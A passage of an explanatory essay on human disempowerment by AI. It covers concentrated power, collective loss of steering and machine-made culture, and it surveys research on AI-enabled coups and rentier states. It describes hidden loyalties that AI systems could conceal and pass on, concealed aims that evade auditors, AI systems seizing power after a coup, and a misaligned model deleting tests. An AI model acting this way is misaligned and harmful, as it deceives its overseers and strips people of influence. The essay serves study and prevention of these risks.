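# Three forms of human disempowerment: concentrated power, collective loss of steering, and human values losing influence

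## Three ways people can lose influence over their future

Human disempowerment is a lasting loss of influence, by people or their values, over the decisions and systems that shape their future. The subject predates computers, but much recent writing concerns artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems can take over work, judgment and creative activity that until now only people could provide. The loss can take three forms.

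Power is concentrated when a few actors gain most of the influence and the rest lose theirs. In an authoritarian regime, for example, a ruler and a small circle command the army, the courts and the press, and everyone else has to live with what they decide.

An arms race that no participant wants is an example of collective loss of steering. Two rival states would each prefer that both stop building missiles, but neither dares to stop first because the other might not follow. Both therefore keep spending money they would rather spend on something else. Each government still has its army and its freedom to decide, but the two cannot reach the outcome they both prefer without a binding agreement.

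In the third form, human-originated values, meaning the culture, ideas and values that arose among humans, lose influence. This could happen in a society where machines compose most of the songs, write most of the novels and coin most of the political slogans, while other machines select what spreads. People would still be free to act, with no tyrant and no ban on human art, but most ideas in circulation would no longer come from them or depend on what they choose to pass on.

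### What the terms mean

An actor's influence over an outcome is how much the outcome would change if the actor wanted something different. In a committee of three that decides by majority, one member's vote settles the matter whenever the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four ways those two can vote. If one member has three votes and the others have one each, the member with three votes decides everything. The other two still take part and hold 40 percent of the votes between them, but they have no influence because they can never change a result.

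The definition refers to wishes as well as actions because an action can have large effects unrelated to what the person wanted. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI system that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. Whatever that person presses will matter enormously, but the result will not follow their wishes, so the remote does little to empower them. A milder example in the same paper is an artist who prompts an AI system. An artist who can carry out a particular vision has more influence over the piece than one who mostly chooses among the system's outputs, which is closer to curating.

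A loss of influence counts as disempowerment only if it lasts. A party is disempowered if its opponents abolish elections, but not if it loses one election and can run again in four years. The term does not imply that the loss is bad. A cruel dictator who permanently loses power is also disempowered, and few people would want to reverse that.

An actor is a person, company, state or AI system that makes choices affecting the outcome. A shipping company that reroutes its fleet is an actor, but the oil price that may have caused the rerouting is not, because it makes no choices. This distinction is easy to forget when discussing "the market" or "the culture", which can strongly affect people's choices even though there is no one to negotiate with.

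An equilibrium is a situation in which no actor gains by changing course alone. When the front rows at a concert stand up, the people behind them have to stand too, until everyone is standing with no better view than before. Anyone who then sits down alone cannot see the stage. Many equilibria are harmless or useful, such as everyone driving on the same side of the road. Collective loss of steering also requires that there is another outcome that all the actors prefer, and that they have no binding agreement that would get them there.

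Displacement means losing influence because others no longer need what one has to offer. For example, if a translator's clients have all moved to machine translation, no law or threat stops her from translating. But those clients no longer have to take her wishes into account, because they can do without her if she refuses to work or asks for better terms.

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs or a set of values becomes practically impossible to change. A country that has laid thousands of kilometres of railway to one gauge will find it very expensive to switch, even if its engineers now think another gauge would be better. Similarly, if a government lets an AI system with fixed values draft its laws and screen every proposal to replace the system, the values its developers happened to give it could persist however much public opinion changes.

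An AI system is aligned if it does what its operators or users intend. If a programmer asks an AI system to fix a program that fails its tests, an aligned system repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, calls this intent alignment and distinguishes it from value alignment, in which the AI follows an impersonal system of values rather than its operator's wishes.

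Intent alignment leaves open whose intentions count. On Borretti's map of possible futures, once people have built intent-aligned superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks), the next branch depends on how many such systems exist. One leads to a world state, a few lead to concentrated power, and many lead to what he calls a "MAD World", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The map also includes a future in which an AI system ends the world by following its operator's orders. These are possibilities rather than forecasts, but they show that even if people fully solved the technical problem of making AI obedient, power could still become concentrated, or several obedient systems could serve rivals caught in a race.

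### Where the division comes from

The three-part division grew out of the discussion of gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any AI seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people steer these systems partly through explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because the systems cannot function without human participation. They warn that both kinds of influence can weaken as AI takes over human labour and thinking, and that the loss could become permanent.

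Gradual disempowerment is still a hypothesis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, treats it as one and contrasts it with older accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. *Position*, the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, is firmer, and its full title states that humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and his co-authors also use "alignment" more broadly than Borretti does. For them, an economy or a state can be aligned with human preferences, and much of their argument is about how that looser fit between institutions and people might break down even if individual AI systems follow instructions.

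Their paper divides the problem by domain into the economy, culture and the state. The three forms instead concern the relation between those who lose influence and those who might gain it, so all three can occur in a single domain. Within the state, for example, a junta may take over the government, two governments may drive each other into an arms race, or an administration may come to run on rules that AI systems drafted from precedents that other AI systems wrote. Citizens end up with less say in each case, but the cases have little else in common.

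A single person's loss of agency is also disempowerment. Someone addicted to a gambling platform or dominated by a controlling employer has lost influence over their own life, even if the rest of society is doing well. Such losses matter to the three forms mainly when they affect many people. For example, a ruler who can manipulate millions of individuals has gained power over a country.

The division also gives more attention to losses caused by how systems work than to the greed of particular people. Greedy people exist everywhere, the reasoning goes, but how often they succeed varies. A country with independent courts and regular elections can survive an ambitious president, so reformers can do more by asking why a power grab would work than by deploring the person who attempts it. This emphasis fits the arms race and the machine-made culture well, since there may be no culprit in either.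 It fits concentrated power less well, because someone has to decide to seize or keep power, and the character of the people who control an army or a leading AI company affects what happens next.

The three forms also seem to differ in likelihood, so an argument against one may not count against the others. One reader, commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment*, thought the case for power concentration was more likely to be robust than the case for complete human disempowerment. The reader named three properties of the present world that make complete disempowerment less likely, but agreed that they would be hard to regain once lost. This is one person's judgment, and the reader admitted that coordination problems were not their specialty. Still, it shows why a single estimate of "the risk of disempowerment" would hide a good deal of disagreement.

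### Five questions for every case

Five questions bring out what kind of loss a given case involves and what might be done about it.

A loss of influence may affect some people, nearly all people, or humanity as a whole, and these cases are easy to confuse. In an election with ten million voters, the chance that one ballot decides the result is tiny, but the voters together decide it, so governments that want to stay in office have to keep a large share of them reasonably content. Each voter benefits from this even if her own ballot never decides the result. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) accepts that a world under AI management would be a disaster from the point of view of a unified humanity, but argues that it might make little practical difference to most individuals, because almost all of them already live with decisions they have no power over. This is correct about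 individuals taken one at a time, but if the electorate as a whole stops mattering, each voter loses a protection that she never personally controlled. Her daily experience may not change until some government takes advantage of that loss.

The three cases differ in who, if anyone, gains the influence that people lose. In the authoritarian regime, the ruler's circle gains it. In the arms race, it may be that no one does, because people can lose influence without anyone else gaining it. Missile manufacturers profit from the race but don't control it. If they decided they wanted peace, the two governments would still distrust each other and would look for other suppliers. The machine-made culture is harder to classify. If one company chooses what its AI systems write and promote, that company has gained the influence, and the case is partly one of concentrated power. If the AI systems have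 goals of their own that shape the result, they have gained it. If songs and slogans spread merely because they hold attention, and no one selects them for any further purpose, no actor has gained it.

*Does anyone want the outcome?* People can work towards a result that they would not choose. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to someone who builds AI at one of the large laboratories and expects humanity to end up permanently disempowered under an AI that is, with luck, benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he believed that nobody could now stop superintelligence and saw no alternative to disempowerment once it arrived. He was more afraid that everyone might die. Teslo adds that many people she has met in San Francisco regard handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Her evidence is a handful of conversations from her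 first three weeks in the city, which is too little to establish what the industry thinks, but it does show that some people are resigned to the outcome and others come closer to approving of it. If nobody wants the outcome, the task is to find an agreement that everyone can trust, but people who do want it will resist, and others will have to outvote, outbargain or restrain them.

People can lose influence because someone coerces them or because something cheaper displaces them and others no longer need them. If a government silences a journalist and a translator runs out of clients, both lose influence, but lifting restrictions helps only the journalist, since the translator is already legally free to work. Coercion also tends to leave evidence that opponents can point to, such as arrests and censorship orders. People may notice displacement late, because it may consist of thousands of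 ordinary decisions to buy a cheaper service, each of them sensible for the buyer. The two can also occur together. A government that can replace its soldiers and workers with machines has less to fear from coercing them, because it no longer depends on their cooperation.

To restore people's influence, a remedy has to make outcomes depend on their wishes again, which is a stricter test than making them better off. A state pension for everyone whom AI puts out of work could keep them comfortable, but if they can't defend it when a government decides to cut it, they have no influence over whether it continues. Requiring human approval can fail in a similar way, because an official who must sign every decision an AI system makes may approve them all without thinking, leaving the outcomes just as they would have been without him. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending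 the official some cases he ought to reject and seeing whether he does. A reform that passes such a test may still come too late if the loss has locked in, since the people who would have to carry it out no longer have the influence to do so.

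## A small group takes power with the help of AI

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually people who already hold posts in the army or the government. It is the clearest case of concentrated power, because a few people set out to gain control at everyone else's expense. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine in *AI-Enabled Coups* how AI could make coups easier, even in established democracies, where they have been rare. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of projects building the most advanced AI.

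Their scenario requires AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 they judged such systems to be far beyond existing AI, though many researchers and company leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years.

### Why rulers have needed people who could refuse

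Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry guns, officials to collect taxes, and workers to produce the goods the state needs. Any of them can refuse an order, work slowly, resign or talk to a journalist. A ruler therefore has to keep many people willing to cooperate, which spreads some power through society even where nobody votes.

Refusing an order can matter even when someone else carries it out. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third official in line carried out the dismissal, but the two resignations had already alerted the public to what the president was doing. Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor within weeks, and he left office the following August.

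Plotters also need cooperation, and they have to ask for it in secret. If a plot needs 20 officers and each independently has a 90 percent chance of going along, the chance that all 20 comply is about 12 percent (0.9^20). But real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI could weaken civilian control of the state, draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studies coups as coordination problems. Whether a unit complies depends partly on who seems to be in control and how much support it expects the plotters to have. A few battalions have therefore sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

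AI could remove the need for this consent. A soldier's willingness to obey depends partly on conscience and on what the soldier thinks of the president, whereas an AI system's depends largely on how its developers trained it. Copies of one system also tend to behave alike. If one copy would help with a coup, twenty probably would, so the 12 percent in the example rises to nearly the chance that a single copy complies. The same uniformity could protect a country if the developers had trained the system to refuse.

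Davidson and colleagues also estimate how large an AI workforce could be. By their estimate, the largest AI company could have enough chips by 2030 to perform about 10²³ arithmetic operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems used computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between one million (10²³ divided by 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ divided by 10¹³) copies. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times the 1,800 hours an average American worker does.

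That range spans a factor of ten thousand, and the assumption about efficiency is a guess. But even the low end is large compared with past projects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Its leaders had to recruit those people and keep them willing to work, whereas the owner of a million AI workers would not have to persuade any of them that the project was a good idea.

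### Obedient machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

An AI workforce of this kind helps a would-be ruler only if it obeys him. Davidson and his co-authors describe three risk factors, the first of which is that an institution's leaders could openly demand AI systems that obey them. In one of their illustrations, tension with a rival power leads military officials to buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots must obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers, in a hurry, train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances.

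In another hypothetical example, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritize his directives. Newspapers protest and officials resign, but the courts let him proceed. The resignations help him because he can fill each vacant post with an AI system. Resignations at the Justice Department hurt President Nixon in 1973 because he still needed people to run it.

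Such loyalty could develop without anyone planning a coup. Leaders have legitimate authority, and an AI system that ignored a minister's lawful instructions would be of little use. It is also hard to specify in advance what the system should do in a constitutional crisis, when a court and a president disagree about what is legal. An AI system may know less about recent events than a human official, which would make it easier to mislead about whether an order is lawful.

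An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve a ministry or an army while working for someone else. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that conceal their aims until they have a chance to act on them, although Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. They expect it to become harder to find as AI takes over building AI, because fewer people will be watching. A system with a hidden loyalty could help pass it on to its successors, until some of them end up in the armed forces. Detection will also improve, but auditors may still fall behind if the company they are inspecting has much better AI than they do or gives them too little access.

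The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. Companies already use some models they have not released, and a few executives or officials could keep the most capable ones to themselves, citing security. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next system and begin using it for personal aims. They would have help with strategy, propaganda and weapons design that no earlier conspirators had, and few colleagues could report them.

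These risk factors make one another worse. An executive with sole use of the best AI could use it to hide loyalties that weaker AI cannot detect. A head of state could ask such an AI how to introduce obedient systems despite the army's reluctance.

80,000 Hours works through an invented case in which a company and a government both play a part. A fictional firm called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president later tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 percent of the country's computing power for AI, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal dies. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright but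 have no reason to, since their systems already draft most of its proposals. Nobody in this story storms a palace, and it shows how hard it could be to name the day on which power changed hands. (Power can also become concentrated without any plot, when a state simply stops depending on its citizens' work.)

A ruler who took power in a coup with the help of AI would depend less on other people than past coup leaders did. Those leaders owed something to the officers who had put them in office and could remove them if disappointed. A ruler with enough loyal AI systems could replace such officers, as well as any workers who went on strike. Davidson and his co-authors add that if the coup took place in the country with the most advanced AI, its leaders might go on to dominate the rest of the world.

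### What makes concentration extreme

Most coups fall far short of that. A general may take over a capital and lose it three years later, and even a firmly established junta has no power over the neighbouring country. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs distinguish such cases from ones that would disempower people on a much larger scale. They define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including against resistance. They call its concentration extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire it, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

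On the first condition, acquisition, Stead and Hobbs point out that only a few companies supply the chips and computing capacity that AI runs on. In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI.

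These figures measure market position, which is only loosely related to political power. Nvidia sells to companies that compete with one another and does not decide what they do with its chips. TSMC makes chips that other companies design. The figures are more useful for showing where someone could apply pressure. A government that controlled three cloud companies could decide who gets to run advanced AI, which would be much harder if thousands of firms owned the hardware.

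An actor can acquire such power without disempowering anyone, so the second condition concerns how the actor uses it. The actor might rig elections, threaten people with automated policing, or control what they read and hear. Companies that a government depends on could also dictate terms to it.

Whether a takeover lasts a decade or becomes permanent depends on whether the rulers can entrench themselves. Rulers have usually fallen because their inner circle turned on them, because foreign rivals outgrew them, or because they died and their successors wanted something else. AI could make each of these less likely. Obedient AI systems could do the inner circle's work, a growing lead in AI could keep foreign rivals behind, and systems built to pursue the ruler's values could continue to do so after the ruler's death. Ordinary people would also have lost the leverage they had when rulers needed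 them as workers and soldiers.

### How likely it is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The pseudonymous author wrote the post for the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies account for about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total.

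The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem. A reader who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that both happen would therefore put the risk from these routes at only about 12 percent. The total risk is higher because people might also attempt a coup if alignment fails, using AI systems that only seem obedient. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could succeed for a time, until the systems took power for themselves.

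The numbers combine one person's judgement with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The author says the ranges are wide. The ranking of the routes is probably more informative than the 23 percent because others can examine the reason for it, which is that a company that wants to take over, unlike a head of government, has to get past its own government.

### Would governments, armies and rivals prevent it?

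A common objection to this scenario is that a government can see a company growing too powerful and can use its courts, police and army to stop it. This reduces only the risk from executives acting alone. If the president is the plotter, or the company's partner, the same courts and police may support the takeover. Linch, a reader commenting on a recent essay about company power, thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise AI companies, giving the executive branch a great deal of control over the goals their systems are trained to pursue.

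In the essay *Could a company overpower nations?*, published in June, Cotra (2026) questions whether governments would remain able to intervene. Cotra starts by observing that police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already rely on AI to find flaws before attackers with AI do. If auditors, police forces and armies come to rely on AI in the same way, and one company's AI is far better than any other, the state may have to depend on that company for protection against the company's own product. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a similar dependence: AI lets a state do more but makes its rulers dependent on whoever provides the AI. For example, a president might gain soldiers who never refuse him but depend for them on a supplier who can refuse him.

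Governments must also want to intervene. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, describes a pledge that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 and that President Trump also signed. The pledge is "morally binding" by its own wording, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. This is fair evidence that the US government was not then building the oversight it would need to notice trouble early, but weaker evidence about what it would do if a company openly threatened it.

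*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that military power is much harder to seize than many AI researchers suppose. The US military has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of its equipment, which is physically guarded and disconnected from the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for some $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most military drones still need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

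He also doubts that armies will automate quickly. Some American cavalry units were still riding horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. A takeover would need many unlikely steps to succeed in turn, so a plotter who could manage any one of them would probably fail at another.

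Steckler is writing about rogue AI that acts against all humans, and his argument is somewhat weaker when the plotter is human. A president already commands the people who guard the army's equipment, so he does not have to break into it. He may need only part of the army if the rest does not intervene. He could also start in the civil service, using loyal AI to monitor people, censor them and pursue opponents. Elected leaders have dismantled democracies from office before, though 80,000 Hours notes that a slide all the way to dictatorship is rare.

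His point about slow adoption is still evidence against Davidson and colleagues' claim that competition could easily lead to rushed deployment. As long as people drive the tanks, a president who orders a coup has to get those people to obey. Decades of slow procurement are a good reason to doubt that this check will disappear within a few years, but a weaker reason to think it will last, since the cavalry eventually gave up its horses. A long war could make armies replace people with AI much faster.

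The third obstacle is competition between developers. If several companies have equally good AI, none of them can overpower the others, and a government can turn to a different supplier. Cotra accepts that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, but she worries that a few months may not always be a small lead. If AI systems took over AI research and progress became ten times faster, a company three months ahead would have a lead equal to thirty months of progress at the earlier pace.

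Much then depends on what the leader could do in those three months, since its rivals may soon speed up as well. If it could develop weapons that threaten the US military, which Cotra finds plausible for a company with exclusive access to superintelligent labour, rivals would catch up too late. But if factories, testing and construction still take years, rivals could catch up in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one without weapons, such as buying up scarce minerals before others see their value, filing huge numbers of patents, or shaping regulation to suit the leader. These all depend on courts and governments continuing to honour the deals.

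80,000 Hours describes several ways power might stay distributed. Automated research might speed progress up only briefly, or good AI might become cheap enough for many firms to offer it. Competition could narrow the differences between models and give ordinary people access to capable ones. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI already gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency, while activists also use it to organise and corruption has become harder to hide. But exposure helps most when someone can act on it. Watergate brought down a president because judges, members of Congress and his own officials could still refuse him.

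Competition between companies does not protect against a president who buys obedient systems from all of them. Davidson and colleagues think a single dominant developer would make a coup significantly more likely, but they still see a serious risk with several developers.

### Somebody still steers

In a fully successful coup of this kind, nearly everyone loses influence, and the plotters' early supporters may lose theirs soon after. Senators, generals and billionaires have more to lose than most people, which gives many of them a reason to oppose it. Ordinary citizens lose their votes and the protection of soldiers who might refuse to shoot them and officials who might resign rather than help rig the vote count.

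Unlike an arms race that neither government can stop, a takeover by a small group leaves identifiable people choosing where society goes, and they could choose differently. If a ruler wants peace or a clean river, he can bring it about. Other people can petition him, bargain with him while he still needs something from them, and blame him for what he does. Some might prefer his decisions to those of a deadlocked parliament. But their preferences would count only as long as he cared about them, and they could not replace him if he stopped.

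The scenario requires at least one person who wants power, though not necessarily total power. Davidson and his co-authors think the most plausible plotters start with moderate aims and take more power as the chance arises. Some may act out of vanity or ideology, and others because they believe a rival would do something terrible if they held back. Davidson and his co-authors don't say how many such people there are, but they think some leaders would consider seizing power only if a clear opportunity appeared. If so, removing the opportunity would help more than screening candidates for ambition.

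In this scenario, machines first replace soldiers and officials, and the ruler can then coerce everyone else. The machines might be bought simply to save money or keep pace with a foreign army, so the early stage may look like modernisation. The people best placed to object are the soldiers and officials who are losing their jobs.

Most of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues recommend are meant to restore the possibility that those asked to help seize power will refuse. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors would check the systems for hidden loyalties. Security rules would apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person could direct enough of it to take over. Cotra likewise wants models to obey the law rather than the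 company that built them, and a third party to verify that they do. Wider access to the best models would also help, though it would reduce safety to some degree.

An AI system that obeys the law preserves people's influence only to the extent that they still influence the law. If a president controls the legislature and the courts, he can make his orders legal, and a strictly law-abiding robot will carry them out. A human soldier might still refuse a legal order to fire on a crowd. Developers could cover such cases by giving AI systems ethical limits beyond what the law requires, but the engineers who write those limits would gain a good deal of influence.

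These protections have to be in place early. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader might remove many of them before seizing power. They expect some to be harder to remove, such as terms of service that the technology itself enforces and oversight that the leader cannot cancel alone. Before a coup, legislators can still refuse to fund a robot army that obeys one person, and officers can refuse to hand over their posts to it.

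## States that do not depend on their citizens' work

Power can also become concentrated without a coup. A government that depends on taxes has to keep its citizens productive and reasonably willing to pay, which gives them bargaining power. A rentier state depends largely on income that its citizens do not produce, usually oil rents (what the oil earns beyond the cost of extracting it). Its ruler can keep taxes low, spend freely on services and favours, and ignore demands that a ruler short of money would have to meet.

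Taxes also affect how citizens behave. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews research on whether natural resources harm a country's politics. One of the few experiments Ross found involved 1,863 villagers in Indonesia's Blora district. Villagers in a "taxation" group monitored public officials more closely afterwards, while those in a "windfall" group did not. People seem to watch public money more carefully when they think of it as theirs.

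### Saudi Arabia and Norway

The Saudi government took about 60 percent of its revenue from oil in 2024. The Norwegian government has taken roughly a third of its revenue from oil and gas in recent years, depending on prices. Yet the two countries are near opposite ends of the Varieties of Democracy project's electoral democracy index, which scores countries from 0 to 1 on the fairness of elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. Norway scores about 0.9, and Saudi Arabia scores close to zero. Saudi Arabia's score of 0.013 from 1975 to 1978 was the lowest for any of the 36 oil producers that Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*.

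People without a political voice can still be well off. Saudi citizens pay no income tax on their wages and have free schooling and health care. Foreign workers, who cannot vote and whom the government can deport, do much of the work in private firms. According to Fair Observer's *Rethinking Rentier State Theory*, Gulf governments look after their people's finances, and in return the people do not rebel. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) is therefore wrong to say that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. But these citizens cannot vote out a ruler who decides to give them less.

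Norway had been a democracy for decades when it began producing oil in 1971. Its government still taxes wages heavily, and it puts its petroleum revenue into a fund from which it normally spends only the expected return, about 3 percent a year. Norwegians therefore kept both their votes and their importance as taxpayers. Guyana, which began producing oil from huge offshore fields in 2019, may turn out to be another exception. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally transformed Guyana's politics.

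### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Saudi Arabia and Norway differ in many ways besides oil, so researchers have turned to larger comparisons. In 2001 Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with large oil exports relative to their economies tended to be less democratic. He has since pointed out that poverty alone can make a country look rich in oil by this measure. The United States produces more oil per person than Nigeria, but Nigeria exports more of its oil because it is too poor to use much at home. In a 2012 book he instead used the value of oil production per person. Between 1960 and 1979, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as those with it.

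Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that researchers making such comparisons can mistake other differences between countries for effects of oil. They assembled data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of any national trait that stays constant. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only 8 tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no sign that oil reduces democracy in their main statistical model, which covered 163 countries up to 2006.

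Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They agreed that many oil states had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had moved much further in that direction. The oil states' gains therefore do not necessarily show that oil helped them become more democratic.

They also argued that a recent change is hard to see in two centuries of data. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Even where oil was plentiful, foreign companies kept most of the profit until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries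 became democratic at more than twice the producers' rate, or five times their rate if "producer" means a country with at least $500 of oil per person.

The estimated effect on a country's democracy score is modest. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers the score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if oil's influence changed in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures understate the effect on autocracies, because their model also includes democracies, where oil seems to make little difference on average. They suspect that the nationalisations explain the timing of the change but concede they cannot prove it.

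Autocrats might also pump more oil, in which case the causation would run the other way. Ross replies that companies avoid badly governed countries. Rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries do. If oil had no effect on politics, autocracies should therefore have less oil than democracies do.

Later work mostly supports the idea of a change around 1980. Lall (2017) corrected for missing data and found a negative relationship between oil and democracy only after the nationalisations. According to Ross, another group of researchers found that a key part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis had left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of 29 studies and found a negative association that varies considerably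 between regions and institutions. Many of the oil-rich autocracies are in the Middle East and North Africa, so that region's history may explain some of the apparent effect of oil, but it cannot easily explain autocracy in Russia, Angola or Gabon.

If oil protects autocrats, they should become weaker as their oil runs down. Andersen and colleagues followed 36 countries through at least ten years of falling production. Ten years after production peaked, 33 had become more democratic. After 15 years, the countries' average democracy score had risen by 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by 13 points in countries where production peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell by about 10 percent of GDP in the first decade, while pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive. Something else in those years could have caused the rise, but the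 scores had not been rising before the peak. Even afterwards, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

This is fairly good evidence that oil has helped autocracies survive since about 1980. The evidence that oil turns democracies into autocracies is much weaker. Some of the studies Ross reviews find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find harm only in democracies that are poor or have weak institutions.

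### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues use the oil states as a partial example of what AI could do to whole societies. They think people easily overlook how much they benefit from their work being needed, because every society so far has depended on human work.

People influence the economy as workers and as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. Anyone who can earn a wage can buy coffee, so farmers, shippers and baristas have a reason to supply it. If AI does the work instead, most people will no longer have wages to spend, and businesses will have less reason to make what those people want. Unions will also lose leverage, because an employer who can use AI has little to fear from a strike.

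Competition can push firms towards this outcome even if their managers would rather keep their staff. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, but training an accountant takes years. Employers also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers but not for software. Once students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which will make human workers harder to find and AI more attractive.

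People might still grow richer for a long time, through investments or state payments, while AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, the more extreme case, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted engineers had to build schools, and educated people were more likely to demand a say in how they were governed. Kulveit and his co-authors cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. AI could provide the revenue and replace both officials and soldiers, who matter so much in a coup. It might also draft and interpret laws that citizens could no longer understand without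 its help. Elections could continue, but ministers would have less to lose by disappointing voters.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, whose title alludes to the comparison with oil, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that once AI replaces people in most economically and militarily important work, states and companies will lose the incentives that led them to invest in ordinary people. Laine assumes that a strong state has needed efficient markets and good schools since the industrial revolution, and that this has aligned its interests unusually well with those of its people. In his original essay of the same name, Drago expects AI capable of replacing people in this way within 1 to 20 years, and thinks the outcome could be locked in as soon as one to five years after such AI becomes widely available. Evidence from oil states gives some reason to expect a slower process. Andersen and Ross found that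 the effect of oil on democracy was almost five times as large over five years as over one, and suggest that it builds up gradually.

The two accounts differ about who might gain. Drago and Laine worry mainly about the people who own or control AI. Kulveit and his co-authors also describe a future in which most economic power effectively passes to AI systems, at the expense of all humans.

A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* argued that it is implausible for AI to become able to do every job and yet remain harmless, because an AI that can run a chemical company can also help someone make chemical weapons. This is a good objection to treating mass unemployment as the only danger. But even if the world avoided the other dangers, a government might still stop caring about citizens it no longer needed.

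### A simple model of a ruler's incentives

Suppose a ruler spends an amount *g* on support for his citizens, such as schools and roads, and collects *k*√*g* from them in tax. Here *k* represents how much taxable income they can produce with a given amount of support. Because of the square root, each extra unit of spending brings in less tax than the one before.

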